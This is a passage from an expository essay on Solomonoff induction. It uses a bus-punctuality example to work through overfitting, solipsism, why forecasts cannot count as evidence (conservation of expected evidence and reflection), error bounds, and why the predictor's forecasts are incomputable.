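Successful prediction is therefore evidence about a program's output and only indirectly about its inner workings. Observations can refute a mechanism that leads to wrong forecasts, but only the prior can rank mechanisms that lead to the same forecasts, and the reliability theorems place few constraints on the prior. This does not make the forecasts worse, but a scientist who wants to know what the world is made of needs some further reason to trust the machine's ranking of programs.

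### Does the rule learn the noise?

A common objection is that Solomonoff induction appears to overfit, because it keeps only the programs that have printed every past bit correctly. If the bits come from a digital camera, they include the random flicker of every pixel, so the remaining programs must contain a lot of detail that has nothing to do with the scene. Statisticians call fitting this kind of noise overfitting, and it tends to make predictions worse. For example, a curve that bends to pass through every data point usually predicts the next point worse than a smooth curve that misses them all by a little. People accept small errors in exchange for a simple theory, but Solomonoff induction appears to rule out any program that makes them.

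In the mixture form, a hypothesis can gain weight without predicting each observation exactly. Suppose the commuter has a record of 1,000 mornings, with the bus on time on 900 of them and no pattern to the late ones. The hypothesis "on time with probability 0.9" gives this exact record a probability of 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, or about 2^(−469). The fair coin gives it a probability of 2^(−1000). The record therefore raises the weight of the 90% hypothesis relative to the fair coin by a factor of about 2^531, even though the 90% hypothesis never predicted which mornings would be late.

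In terms of programs, the 90% hypothesis is a short code followed by input that the machine uses as a source of randomness. About 469 bits of that input specify which of the 1,000 buses were late, and these bits do reproduce the noise exactly, as the objection says. But the next morning depends on bits further along the tape, which the observations so far don't determine. Nine tenths of the possible values of those bits, by weight, make the machine print a 1, so the hypothesis still gives a 90% forecast.

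A program could instead store the whole record as a list and then continue with another pattern, such as late buses forever. If the late mornings really are patternless, the list will almost certainly take about as many bits as the random input did, and the program will need more bits to specify that pattern. Memorising the noise therefore gives it no advantage. Every program has to account for the noise somehow, which lowers all their weights by about the same factor, and that factor cancels when we divide by the total.

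The rule also trades simplicity against fit, as the objection requires. Suppose the commuter suspects that Mondays are worse. A hypothesis that puts the chance of a late bus at 30% on Mondays and 5% on the other four weekdays might need 15 more bits of code than the plain 90% hypothesis, so it starts with about 1/33,000 of the weight. If it is true, it gains an average of about 0.32 bits a week, so its odds against the simpler hypothesis grow by about a quarter each week. The odds become even after roughly 47 weeks. If Mondays are no different, its odds fall further instead.

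A single exception eliminates a strict law with no allowance for error, however well it did before. In the three-hypothesis example, a hundred punctual mornings followed by one late bus would eliminate both A and B and leave all the weight on the fair coin. The forecast for the next morning would drop to one half, which is absurd. The update rule is working properly here, but the list is too short. On a longer list, "on time with probability 0.99" would have ranked just behind "all ones" and would now take over. Solomonoff's list contains every computable hypothesis of this kind, including each strict law with a computable margin of error attached. Rathmanner and Hutter handle the truly random events implied by quantum mechanics in a similar way, by giving the machine a source of random input.

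The objection does hold against a cruder rule that predicts using only the shortest program with a completely fixed future. On a noisy record, that program would predict one arbitrary continuation. Solomonoff induction avoids this by keeping all the programs that fit the record.

### Does the rule imply solipsism?

Solipsism is the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Solomonoff induction gives probability zero to solipsism being false. According to the post, all the probability goes to world models that are one-dimensional sequences of states, in which each state has exactly one successor unless the sequence ends. Such a world seems able to contain only a stream of experience.

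Replies under the post point out that this confuses a model with its predictions. The predictions concern a sequence, but the model behind them can have any structure that a program can compute. One reply describes a model that contains the general rules of a universe, 13.7 billion years of history and a particular observer with particular senses, and uses all of this to predict a single bit, say with probability 0.9 for a 0 and 0.1 for a 1. Such a model takes many bits to specify, so its weight is small but not zero. Another reply describes a model in which simple laws govern an eternal universe, but which predicts that the sequence will soon stop because the camera that supplies it is about to break.

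The machine writes the observation string on its output tape, which is why the string is one-dimensional, but its work tape can hold a model of a world that contains galaxies.

The post's author later added a note that limits the charge to deterministic computing. This doesn't seem to help, because, as one of the replies observes, deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines can compute the same functions. (Another reply notes that a Solomonoff predictor can't even model itself, which it calls almost the opposite of solipsism. The predictor is incomputable, so no program on its list contains an exact copy of it.)

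The author made a better argument in the discussion, that the original theory never mentions a larger reality around the predicted sequence. The formula for M does refer only to output. Someone replied that infinitely many programs containing a larger reality fit any given string, and that all of them have positive weight. The same person suspects that a general model of the universe plus a "you are here" of fixed size comes close to the shortest description of what we observe. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang similarly describes hypotheses about real observers as a universe together with a location in time and space (the locator). He adds that we don't know how to relate felt experience to strings of symbols, a difficulty that no update can remove.

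The suspicion about short descriptions is plausible for a rich enough record. Suppose the commuter observes the bus, the traffic report on the radio and a colleague's complaints about the drive to work. When there is a traffic jam, all three change together. A program that simulates the jam accounts for all three changes with a single cause. A program that generates each of the three separately gives such coincidences a low probability, so it loses weight every time one occurs. A lifetime of observations that fit together in this way may give a great deal of support to an outside world, though three bits about a bus give none.

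That argument works only against solipsist programs that predict worse. Another program could compute the jam, use it to get every forecast right, and still count as solipsist because we choose to interpret its calculations as the workings of a single mind. No future observation would distinguish it from a program with a real road in it, since both would output the same bits.

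## Why can a predicted event not count as evidence?

Each update uses only one new piece of information, the bit just observed. There is no bit yet for tomorrow's bus, however sure the commuter is that it will be on time. Sterkenburg defines a predictor as a function from finite binary sequences to probability distributions over the next bit. Its only input is the sequence of observed bits, so there is no separate input for a forecast.

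The commuter can add a predicted 1 to the end of the string and calculate again. The result is a forecast for the morning after, assuming the predicted bus is punctual. That may be useful for planning, but it gives no reason to change today's weights.

Even if evidence for a hypothesis is probably on its way, that is no reason to raise the hypothesis's weight now, because the present weights already take that expectation into account. This follows from a proof of a few lines, not just from how we define evidence.

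### The average of tomorrow's weights

If hypothesis i has weight w_i(x) after the observation string x and the next bit is b, the update multiplies that weight by ν_i(b | x) / ξ(b | x), the hypothesis's probability for b divided by the mixture's. Assume for now that each hypothesis's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. To find the average of the possible new weights, we multiply each by the predicted probability of its bit and add:

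Σ_b ξ(b | x) · w_i(xb) = Σ_b ξ(b | x) · w_i(x) · ν_i(b | x) / ξ(b | x)

= w_i(x) · Σ_b ν_i(b | x)

= w_i(x)

The update divides by the bit's predicted probability and the average multiplies by it, so the two cancel. (A bit with predicted probability zero drops out of the sum.)

We can check this on the three hypotheses from the bus example, "all ones" (A), "alternating" (B) and "fair coin" (C), after one punctual morning.

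| | Weight now | If the next bit is 1 (chance 9/14) | If the next bit is 0 (chance 5/14) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | 8/9 | 0 | 9/14 × 8/9 = 4/7 |
| B | 2/7 | 0 | 4/5 | 5/14 × 4/5 = 2/7 |
| C | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/14 + 1/14 = 1/7 |

The weights will certainly change tomorrow, with A's going from 4/7 to either 8/9 or 0. Only the expected value of A's new weight is fixed in advance, at 4/7.

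The same cancellation happens over any number of bits. The commuter could list all 1,024 possible records of the next ten mornings and calculate A's weight after each one. The average of those weights, weighted by the predicted probability of each record, would still be 4/7.

A deserves no credit now for data that would favour it if it were true, because the same reasoning works for its rivals. Someone certain of A expects a 1 tomorrow, which would raise A to 8/9. Someone certain of B expects a 0, which would raise B from 2/7 to 4/5. Someone certain of the fair coin expects C to gain slightly on average, from 1/7 to 7/45. All three can't gain at once, and when we average over the three points of view by their present weights, none of them has an expected gain.

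### Counting a forecast as data

If the commuter decides that the bus will probably be punctual tomorrow and records it as punctual the night before, the probability of A rises from 4/7 to 8/9, and the probability that the next bus will be punctual rises from 9/14 to 17/18. Nothing has happened to justify either change. The commuter could then use the higher forecast as a reason to record another punctual bus, and so on. Nine imagined punctual mornings would raise the probability of A to 2048/2049 before the second real bus had come.

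The mistake is to count the case in which the bus is on time and ignore the case in which it is late and A falls to 0. Discounting the forecast doesn't fix this. If a commuter takes only 9/14 of the rise, because the chance of a punctual bus is 9/14, A still ends up at 38/49, or about 0.78. That is 10/49 above 4/7, and the excess exactly equals the expected fall from the late case (5/14 × 4/7).

Entering tomorrow's bit into the record early is harmless if every surviving hypothesis gives it the same probability. The weights stay the same, as they would after the real observation. A completely certain event is the extreme example. So a predicted event can safely go into the record early only if it has no bearing on which hypothesis is true.

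The commuter can lose money by treating the forecast as data. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the bus is on time tomorrow. In the evening the commuter values it at 64p, and after entering the forecast as data, at 94p. A friend who buys the ticket from the commuter at the first price and sells it back at the second makes 30p that evening, whether or not the bus is on time. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls such a pair of deals a double trade. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he describes a boy named Pierino who sells three marbles for one block, knowing that a year later he will think nine blocks a fair price for the same marbles.

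### Conservation of expected evidence

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. An evil life proved a woman guilty, and so did a good one, since witches dissemble. If she showed fear in prison, that was proof, and if she showed none, that was proof as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky opens his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with this case and explains what is wrong with it in terms of probability. For any hypothesis H and any possible observation E,

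P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The present probability of guilt is a weighted average of the probability after seeing fear and the probability after seeing calm, so fear can raise it only if calm would lower it.

This is the averaging result again, for one hypothesis and one yes-or-no observation. LessWrong's reference entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's name for it emphasizes the size of the changes as well as their direction, since a likely small gain has to balance an unlikely large loss. After ten punctual mornings, an eleventh would raise the probability of A only from 2048/2049 to 4096/4097. The bus has a 1 in 4,098 chance of being late, which would reduce the probability of A to 0.

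Yudkowsky concludes that you can look for evidence to test a theory, but you cannot plan a search that you expect, on average, to make you more confident in it. If an inquiry looks certain to favour one side, either you have misjudged what the results would show, or your present probability for that side is too low and you should raise it based on what you already know.

### The reflection principle

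Van Fraassen reached a related principle by thinking about a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and will revise it overnight for the morning news. Suppose his manual shows that every possible set of overnight data would lead to a revised chance below 20%. Then we know, before seeing the data, that something is wrong with the 50%.

Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle rules this out. Your present opinion about an event must lie within the range of the opinions you think you may hold about it later. For someone with exact probabilities, he derives a sharper version:

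P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r

Here p_t(A) is the probability you will give A at a later time t. On the supposition that you will later give A a probability of r, you should give it r now. So your present probability equals the average of the probabilities you expect to have. Van Fraassen points out that anyone who always updates by Bayes' rule satisfies the general principle. He doesn't think rationality demands Bayes' rule, and he offers reflection as a weaker requirement for people who update in other ways.

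Reflection has us defer to beliefs we don't hold yet, but it only lets us check present beliefs against one another and adds no information about the world. To know tonight that A's weight will be 8/9 tomorrow, the commuter would have to know either that the bus will be on time or that every possible observation leads to 8/9. In the first case, the commuter must have learned about the bus from something already observed. In the second, A's weight is already 8/9, by the averaging proof.

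People can also have good reason to distrust their later beliefs. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the known counterexamples into six kinds.

| What you foresee | What is wrong with the later belief |
|---|---|
| You will take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. | The drug produces it, or feeds you false evidence. |
| You are eating spaghetti now. Later you will remember only that you have it for one dinner in ten. | You will have lost data. |
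| Monks are taking you to Shangri-La over the mountains, after a coin toss. Had it gone the other way, you would have travelled by sea and they would have given you false memories of mountains. On arrival you will be only half sure of your route. | You will no longer trust data that you can trust now. |
| Persi, an eloquent magician, will convince you that he knows how a coin landed. At present you are 90% sure that he knows. | You will give his word too much weight. |
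| You will attend a university whose professors think we may choose what to believe, and you will probably come to believe in God. | This depends on whether the place spoils your judgement or improves it. |
| You are a scientist in a small town, excited about a discovery. Most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. | Possibly nothing. |

Briggs fixes the principle by restricting it to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that what they take as evidence will be true. With some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present beliefs, the restricted principle follows from the probability axioms. When the conditions fail, you subtract the error you expect. For example, if Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed right. You will be certain of heads once he reports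 it, but your present belief in heads, on the assumption that he will report it, should be 95%.

An ideal predictor meets both conditions by construction, because it never loses an observed bit and its weights change only through the update. The exceptions therefore don't affect the averaging proof. For ordinary people, they are another reason not to treat a predicted belief as evidence.

The small-town scientist is the hardest case because the expected doubt is reasonable. Briggs describes the intuition behind the counterexample as "expecting evidence against H is not the same as possessing evidence against H." Yet Briggs holds that a scientist who meets the two conditions should lower their confidence today. Arithmetic supports this. If the scientist thinks there is an 80% chance that their confidence will drop to 1%, then even with complete certainty in the remaining cases, their average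 future confidence is only about 21%, which is inconsistent with a present confidence of 90%.

The future event still doesn't count as evidence here. The scientist expects to have doubts because of what happened to other small-town scientists, and their record is past data that bears directly on the discovery. Imagining the doubts of three months from now is an indirect way of noticing how much that record already matters.

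Philosophers also disagree about what betting arguments show here. A double trade threatens anyone who violates reflection, even the person who sensibly refuses to believe that they can fly. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether we should therefore distrust all betting arguments that run over time, including the best-known one for Bayes' rule. Briggs thinks we can keep the argument for Bayes' rule, because a person who breaks that rule is incoherent, whereas a person who breaks reflection may only doubt their own future judgement. The averaging proof uses no bets, so it doesn't depend on how this disagreement is settled.

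### When the next bit may never come

The proof assumed that each hypothesis's probabilities for the next bit add up to 1. Solomonoff's prior breaks this assumption because some programs print for a while and then stop. We can see the effect by adding a fourth hypothesis, D, which prints a single 1 and then stops. Let the priors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| | Prior | After 1 | After 11 | After 10 |
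|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "all ones" | 1/2 | 8/15 | 16/17 | 0 |
| B, "alternating" | 1/4 | 4/15 | 0 | 8/9 |
| C, "fair coin" | 1/8 | 1/15 | 1/17 | 1/9 |
| D, "1, then nothing" | 1/8 | 2/15 | 0 | 0 |

After the first punctual morning, the predicted probability is 17/30 for another 1 and 9/30 for a 0. The remaining 4/30 belongs to D. A's weighted sum still equals its current weight, because 17/30 × 16/17 = 8/15. But the two probabilities add up to only 26/30, so we have to divide by 26/30 to get A's average weight over the cases in which another bit arrives. The result is 8/13, or about 0.62, compared with 0.53 now.

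The expected rise looks like a breach of conservation because it assumes that another bit will arrive. Any bit would refute D, and the other three hypotheses would then divide D's share in proportion to their own weights, which gives 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The arrival of another bit is therefore evidence in itself, and after one morning the commuter doesn't have it yet. Adopting 8/13 today would mean counting a forecast as data. This mistake is easy to miss because we hardly notice that we are predicting a next observation.

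If we treat silence as a third outcome, A's average weight after the next observation again equals its current weight. A has weight 0 and D has weight 1 in that outcome, so A's average is 13/15 × 8/13 + 2/15 × 0 = 8/15. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that this works for every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1. Each such semimeasure extends to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite strings together, which gives each finite string the probability that was missing there.

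Nobody can tell from the string that the third outcome has happened, though, because a sequence that has ended looks just like one whose next bit is late. D has a weight of 2/15 now and 0 in every later state of belief the commuter could reach by observing a bit, so its present weight lies outside the range that General Reflection allows. Van Fraassen exempts a similar case from his principle. If you believe that you will be dead or in a coma at the later time, you will have no opinions then for your present ones to agree with. But the commuter only gives some probability to having no later opinion, so the silent outcome has to be included in the average with the others.

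Programs that stop can cause belief in a hypothesis to fall even when the data fit it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, study the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A program that stops without having printed a non-black raven will never print one, so they count it in favour of the hypothesis. Any further observation rules that program out. They prove that on any computable infinite sequence without non-black ravens, belief in the hypothesis falls infinitely often, although it tends to 1.

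The bus example has the same feature. "The bus is never late" is true under A and D, which together have a weight of 2/3 after the first morning. Given that another bit arrives, the expected weight of the statement is only 8/13.

The rescaling that Solomonoff favoured would turn the predictions in the example into 17/26 and 9/26, the same forecasts we would get by dropping D at the start and giving A, B and C weights of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Leike and Hutter show that after this correction, belief in black ravens falls only finitely often on such sequences. The averaging proof then also holds without adjustment. But the rescaling assumes that there will always be a next bit. This is reasonable for forecasting a sequence that you know will continue, but you can't use the rescaled predictions to work out whether a sequence will continue, because they already assume that it will.

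The missing probability is not clearly a reason to worry about real endings. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) equates it with an agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about the next bit. The 4/30 could then belong to either bit, so the chance that the bus is on time lies between 17/30 and 21/30. Neither interpretation adds anything to the observation string before the bus comes.

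### Legitimate uses of the future

A hypothesis can still describe the future, or even compute it first. One program might work out the bus company's timetable for the whole year, including the closure of the line in June, before it prints its first bit. The update depends only on the output, so the program is not ruled out, and neither is its June closure, as long as its bits match the observations.

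A published forecast differs from a private one because hearing it is an observation. Suppose the local radio announces one evening that tomorrow's bus will be late, and that it makes this announcement before 80% of late buses and 20% of punctual ones. On the three-hypothesis list, after one punctual morning, the announcement lowers the weight of A from 0.57 to 0.28 and raises that of B from 0.29 to 0.55. The commuter is right to change the weights before the bus comes, since the announcement is already part of the observed string. If the bus is then late, B rises to 4/5, as it would have without the announcement. The announcement was evidence only about whether the bus would be late, so it adds nothing once the commuter has seen that it is.

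By contrast, reading the commuter's own forecast, such as "9/14" written on a note on the fridge, doesn't change the probabilities of A, B and C. The note is also something to observe, but the forecast follows by arithmetic from the record and the priors, so A, B and C all give it the same probability.

Trends cause more confusion because a graph often shows the record and the projection as a single line. Suppose a bus was late twice in January, four times in February and eight times in March. These data favour "lateness doubles every month" over "lateness is constant". The sixteen late buses projected for April follow from the doubling hypothesis, so citing them as further evidence for it counts the data from January to March twice.

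Continuing the projection can still teach us something. Sixteen doubles to thirty-two, but May has only about twenty-two working mornings, so lateness can't double every month indefinitely. The commuter has learned that the hypothesis was impossible from the start, and may rightly abandon it without seeing another bus. An ideal predictor would never have to make such a correction, because it has already computed every consequence of every program. People haven't done this, so thinking through a distant consequence is one of the better ways for them to find a mistake in a theory. The six o'clock forecaster could find his mistake the same way, by running through the possible nights.

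### A test for arguments from the future

When an argument about the present has a premise about the future, that premise can enter the calculation as data, as part of a hypothesis or through the prior. Suppose someone offers the premise that a bus line will close in June as a reason to believe that the bus company is short of money today.

The premise can enter as data only through something a person has already observed, such as a notice at the stop announcing the closure. The evidence is then the notice, not the closure itself, and its strength depends on how much more likely the notice would be if the company were short of money than if it weren't.

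The closure may instead be part of a hypothesis that a company short of money cuts maintenance in spring and closes the line in June. If the buses have been breaking down since March, this hypothesis can gain weight, because it gave those breakdowns a higher probability than its rivals did. It gains no weight from the predicted June closure, however vividly someone describes it. In such an argument, we should look for the step that connects the future event to something observed now, and ask what probability each rival hypothesis gives to that observation.

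Two hypotheses may agree on every observation to date but differ on whether there will be a closure in June. Only the prior separates them, so anyone who prefers one is defending its starting weight. That defence may be a good one, perhaps because the hypothesis without the closure is simpler, but it then rests on simplicity and gets no support from the event in June.

A long argument may use the same premise in more than one of these three ways, and then each use needs its own justification. If the argument uses the premise in a way that fits none of the three, someone has treated a forecast as observed data.

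## How reliable is a predictor that uses only the past, and can anyone run it?

Solomonoff induction uses only the observed bits, and its forecasts provably become very good in the long run if some program can compute the process behind the data. The proofs are short and mostly use dominance, which means that for any given hypothesis, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. However, no program can produce these forecasts.

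### The cost of starting without the right hypothesis

The usual score for comparing forecasters is *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. By the chain rule, the losses along a string x add up to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole string.

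If hypothesis i has prior weight w_i, the mixture satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w_i · ν_i(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν_i(x) − log₂ w_i

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w_i bits, a result that Sterkenburg presents as the mixture's optimality. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the string grows. Over 10,000 mornings, that averages at most a hundredth of a bit per morning.

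If the bus in the three-hypothesis example is always on time, the "all ones" hypothesis loses nothing. It started with a weight of 1/2, so the mixture can lose at most one bit in total. After two mornings the mixture has lost 0.83 bits, because it gave the string 11 a probability of 9/16. Its total loss gets closer to one bit each morning but never reaches it.

This bound holds for every string, wherever the data come from, even if an opponent picks them. But it is only relative to the hypotheses in the mixture, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may predict as badly as they do.

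If a program on the list generates the data without any randomness, the relative guarantee becomes an absolute one, because that program's predictions have zero loss. Suppose the program has a weight of 2^(−1000). (A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the size of a twenty-word sentence in a text file.) M's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits. Someone who always bets on the bit to which M gives the higher probability will be wrong at most 1,000 times in total, because each wrong bet means that M gave the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to M's loss.

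### Solomonoff's theorem of 1978

Many sources involve chance. Even someone who knows the true probabilities μ can't predict every bit of such a source, so the best a predictor can do is match μ. Solomonoff proved that for every computable μ,

Σ_t E[(M(1 | x_1…x_{t−1}) − μ(1 | x_1…x_{t−1}))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

E stands for the average over the strings that μ might generate. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, yet its total is finite. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, first rescales M so that its forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1, then argues roughly as follows. (A constant that depends on the universal machine comes on top, unless the weights are exactly 2^(−K).)

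1. At a given step, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the predictor's. The quantity y ln(y/z) + (1−y) ln((1−y)/(1−z)), the *relative entropy*, is the average extra log loss from using z instead of y, in units of the natural logarithm.
2. By the chain rule, the expected sum of these quantities over all steps equals the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the whole string.
3. By dominance, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), so that average is at most K(μ) · ln 2.
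4. The relative entropy at each step is at least 2(y − z)². The squared errors therefore add up to at most half of K(μ) · ln 2.

The same proof works for the commuter who gave the reliable and the erratic line a weight of 0.5 each, with 0.5 in place of 2^(−K(μ)). If the line is reliable, the total expected squared error is at most about 0.35. The first forecast is 0.7 when it should be 0.9, a squared error of 0.04, which leaves at most 0.31 for all later mornings.

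For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. Fewer than 35,000 steps in the whole infinite sequence can therefore have an expected squared error above 0.01 (a forecast off by ten percentage points), because 35,000 such steps would bring the total above 350. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 3.5 million steps have an expected squared error above 0.0001, or one percentage point.

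Whether 35,000 is a small number depends on how fast the data arrive. A digital camera delivers that many bits in a fraction of a second, while a commuter who records one bit each morning would need 96 years to collect them.

These figures are averages over all the sequences the source might produce, and a single run can do worse. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) cites a stronger inequality that covers single runs. For the 1,000-bit source, it implies a probability above 99% that fewer than 71,000 steps have a squared error above 0.01.

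### How many wrong guesses?

Sometimes we have to guess the next bit rather than give it a probability. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses by someone who knows μ and always names the likelier bit. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't bound how many more errors the universal predictor makes. Hutter points out that the informed guesser's chance of error at step n might shrink like 1/n² while the universal predictor's shrinks like 1/n. The squared differences would then have a finite sum, but the universal predictor's expected number of errors would be infinite even though E is finite.

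Hutter rules this out in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* by showing that the excess is at most 2S + 2√(E·S), where S is at most K(μ) · ln 2. For large E, the excess therefore grows no faster than the square root of E, so the total is E + O(√E).

Suppose that K(μ) is 1,000 and that even the informed guesser is wrong one time in ten. In a million steps, the informed guesser makes 100,000 errors and the universal predictor makes at most about 118,000, or 18% more. In a hundred million steps, the informed guesser makes 10 million errors and the universal predictor makes at most 10.17 million, which is less than 2% more.

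### The bounds don't fix when the errors come

All these results limit the total error over a sequence of predictions. Hutter warns that, after a fixed number of observations, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". For example, a source that prints a million 1s and then only 0s has a short program, so the bound on M's total error is small. But when the switch comes, M will give another 1 a probability close to 1.

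An observer also can't work out how much of the total error is still to come, because that would require knowing K(μ), which depends on the source the observer is trying to identify. Even after a long run of good forecasts, most of the errors could still be ahead.

With a slightly different measure of error, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the expected total of future errors after n observations by (K(μ | x_1…x_n) + K(n)) · ln 2, plus a constant, where K(μ | x_1…x_n) is the length of the shortest program for μ given the observed string. Suppose the source shows the same picture repeatedly, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. Before the first showing, the bound is hundreds of thousands of errors. After it, a short program can copy the picture from the observed data, so the bound drops to a handful.

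If the future is unlike the past, the record doesn't help to describe μ, and the bound stays high. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as an advance on Hume, because the bound includes a term for how much the future resembles the past rather than assuming that it does. That seems mathematically right, but it is little help to someone partway through the sequence, who would need to know the future to calculate the term.

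For individual steps, Hutter could prove only a weak bound. After n ones in a row, M assigns a probability of 2^(−K(n)) to a 0, up to a constant factor, because some programs print 1s for n steps and then switch, and they need about K(n) bits to specify when to switch. This probability is usually 1/n or less, but it jumps when n has a short description. If the sun has risen every day so far, M assigns a higher probability to it failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around then. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but notes that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so large jumps must be rare.

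### Convergence about the whole future

So far the forecasts have concerned one bit at a time. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers the entire future at once. Applied to M, it gives, with μ-probability 1,

sup_A | M(A | x_1…x_t) − μ(A | x_1…x_t) | → 0 as t grows

A ranges over all events, including "the bus is never late again", which no finite record could confirm. The largest difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to any such event shrinks to zero as the record grows. The theorem requires the predictor to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, and dominance ensures this. So a predictor can reach accurate probabilities for events in the distant future without using any of those events as evidence. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, though, and convergence can fail on a set of sequences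 with μ-probability 0.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the result doesn't require the observations to be independent, or the source to behave the same way over time. It does require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true source must be on the list of hypotheses. A predictor that is part of the world it predicts has trouble meeting this condition, because if M's own forecasts influence the data, the source may be incomputable, and then no program on the list matches it. The paper solves this problem with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

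### If no program generates the data

The log-loss bound still holds when the source isn't computable, but convergence can fail completely. For example, suppose a world always produces whichever bit M assigns a lower probability. M never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its total log loss after n steps is at least n bits, and its predictions never improve.

No computable predictor does much better in that world. The log-loss bound implies that hypothesis i loses at least n + log₂ w_i bits, which is within a constant of the n bits a fair coin would lose.

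A less extreme example is a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule of succession is computable and learns to predict such a coin well. M dominates every computable predictor, including Laplace's rule, so it does equally well up to a constant. Hutter shows more generally that if some computable mixture predicts an incomputable source well, M does too.

Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's twentieth-century defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail, but argued that it succeeds if any method can. The corresponding claim about M, that it succeeds if any predictor in the pool does, is true when success is measured by total log loss. Sterkenburg adds that it is false when success means convergence, because M doesn't converge on every sequence on which some predictor in the pool converges. The log-loss version seems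 the best reply to a critic who doubts that nature is computable, since it requires only that some program predict nature well. But people can't run M, though they could run the predictors it is compared with.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to base induction on logic. The argument shows that no predictor can both converge on every computable sequence and be computable itself, although both requirements are reasonable. Sterkenburg's simplified form of the argument goes like this.

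1. Suppose that a program P meets both requirements.
2. Run P to get its probability that the first bit is 1. If this is 1/2 or less, write down a 1. Otherwise write down a 0.
3. Give P the string so far, treat the next bit in the same way, and continue forever.

Because P is a program, these steps also form a program, so the sequence they produce is computable. P never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. It therefore fails to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts the first requirement.

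We can try this on Laplace's rule. Its first forecast for a 1 is 1/2, so we write a 1. The forecast rises to 2/3, so we write a 0. It returns to 1/2, so we write another 1. The forecasts continue with 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and 1/2, and the sequence is 1010101…. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. We could add "alternating" to the predictor's list, but the same method would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor fails to predict.

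M converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program computes its forecasts.

### Approximating the forecasts

A program can at least approximate M(x) from below, but it can't approximate the forecasts in the same way. A forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and our estimates of both numbers keep rising. Our estimate of the ratio may go up when we find another program that prints x1 and down when we find one that prints x0.

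Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that the forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below, with estimates that never exceed the true value. If its estimate that the next symbol is 1 passes 1/2, the true forecast must also be above 1/2. We run the program in parallel on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, until the estimate for one of them passes 1/2. This must happen, because "1 forever" is a computable sequence and M converges on it. We add a 0 to that string, then search for another run of 1s in the same way, add another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives less than 1/2 to each of its infinitely many 0s, which contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences.

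The forecasts of both M and its rescaled version are only *limit computable*, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states. This means a program can print a series of estimates that approaches the right value, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is. Anyone who uses the forecast has to stop the program at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Relaxing the standard of computability further doesn't help, because the diagonal arguments work again at every higher level.

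### Is it still a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems despite all this. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the idea by comparing it to chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play. No computer will ever do this, but a program that searched a small part of the tree beat the world champion in 1997. They suggest that a calculation that would take too long may, in practice, differ little from one that no program can do.

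Sterkenburg disagrees. He argues that M was a standard because it converges on every computable sequence, and no computable approximation does. Neth uses this point to pose a dilemma for the method's defenders. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate M excludes almost nothing, since for any computable method we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that needed so much mathematics.

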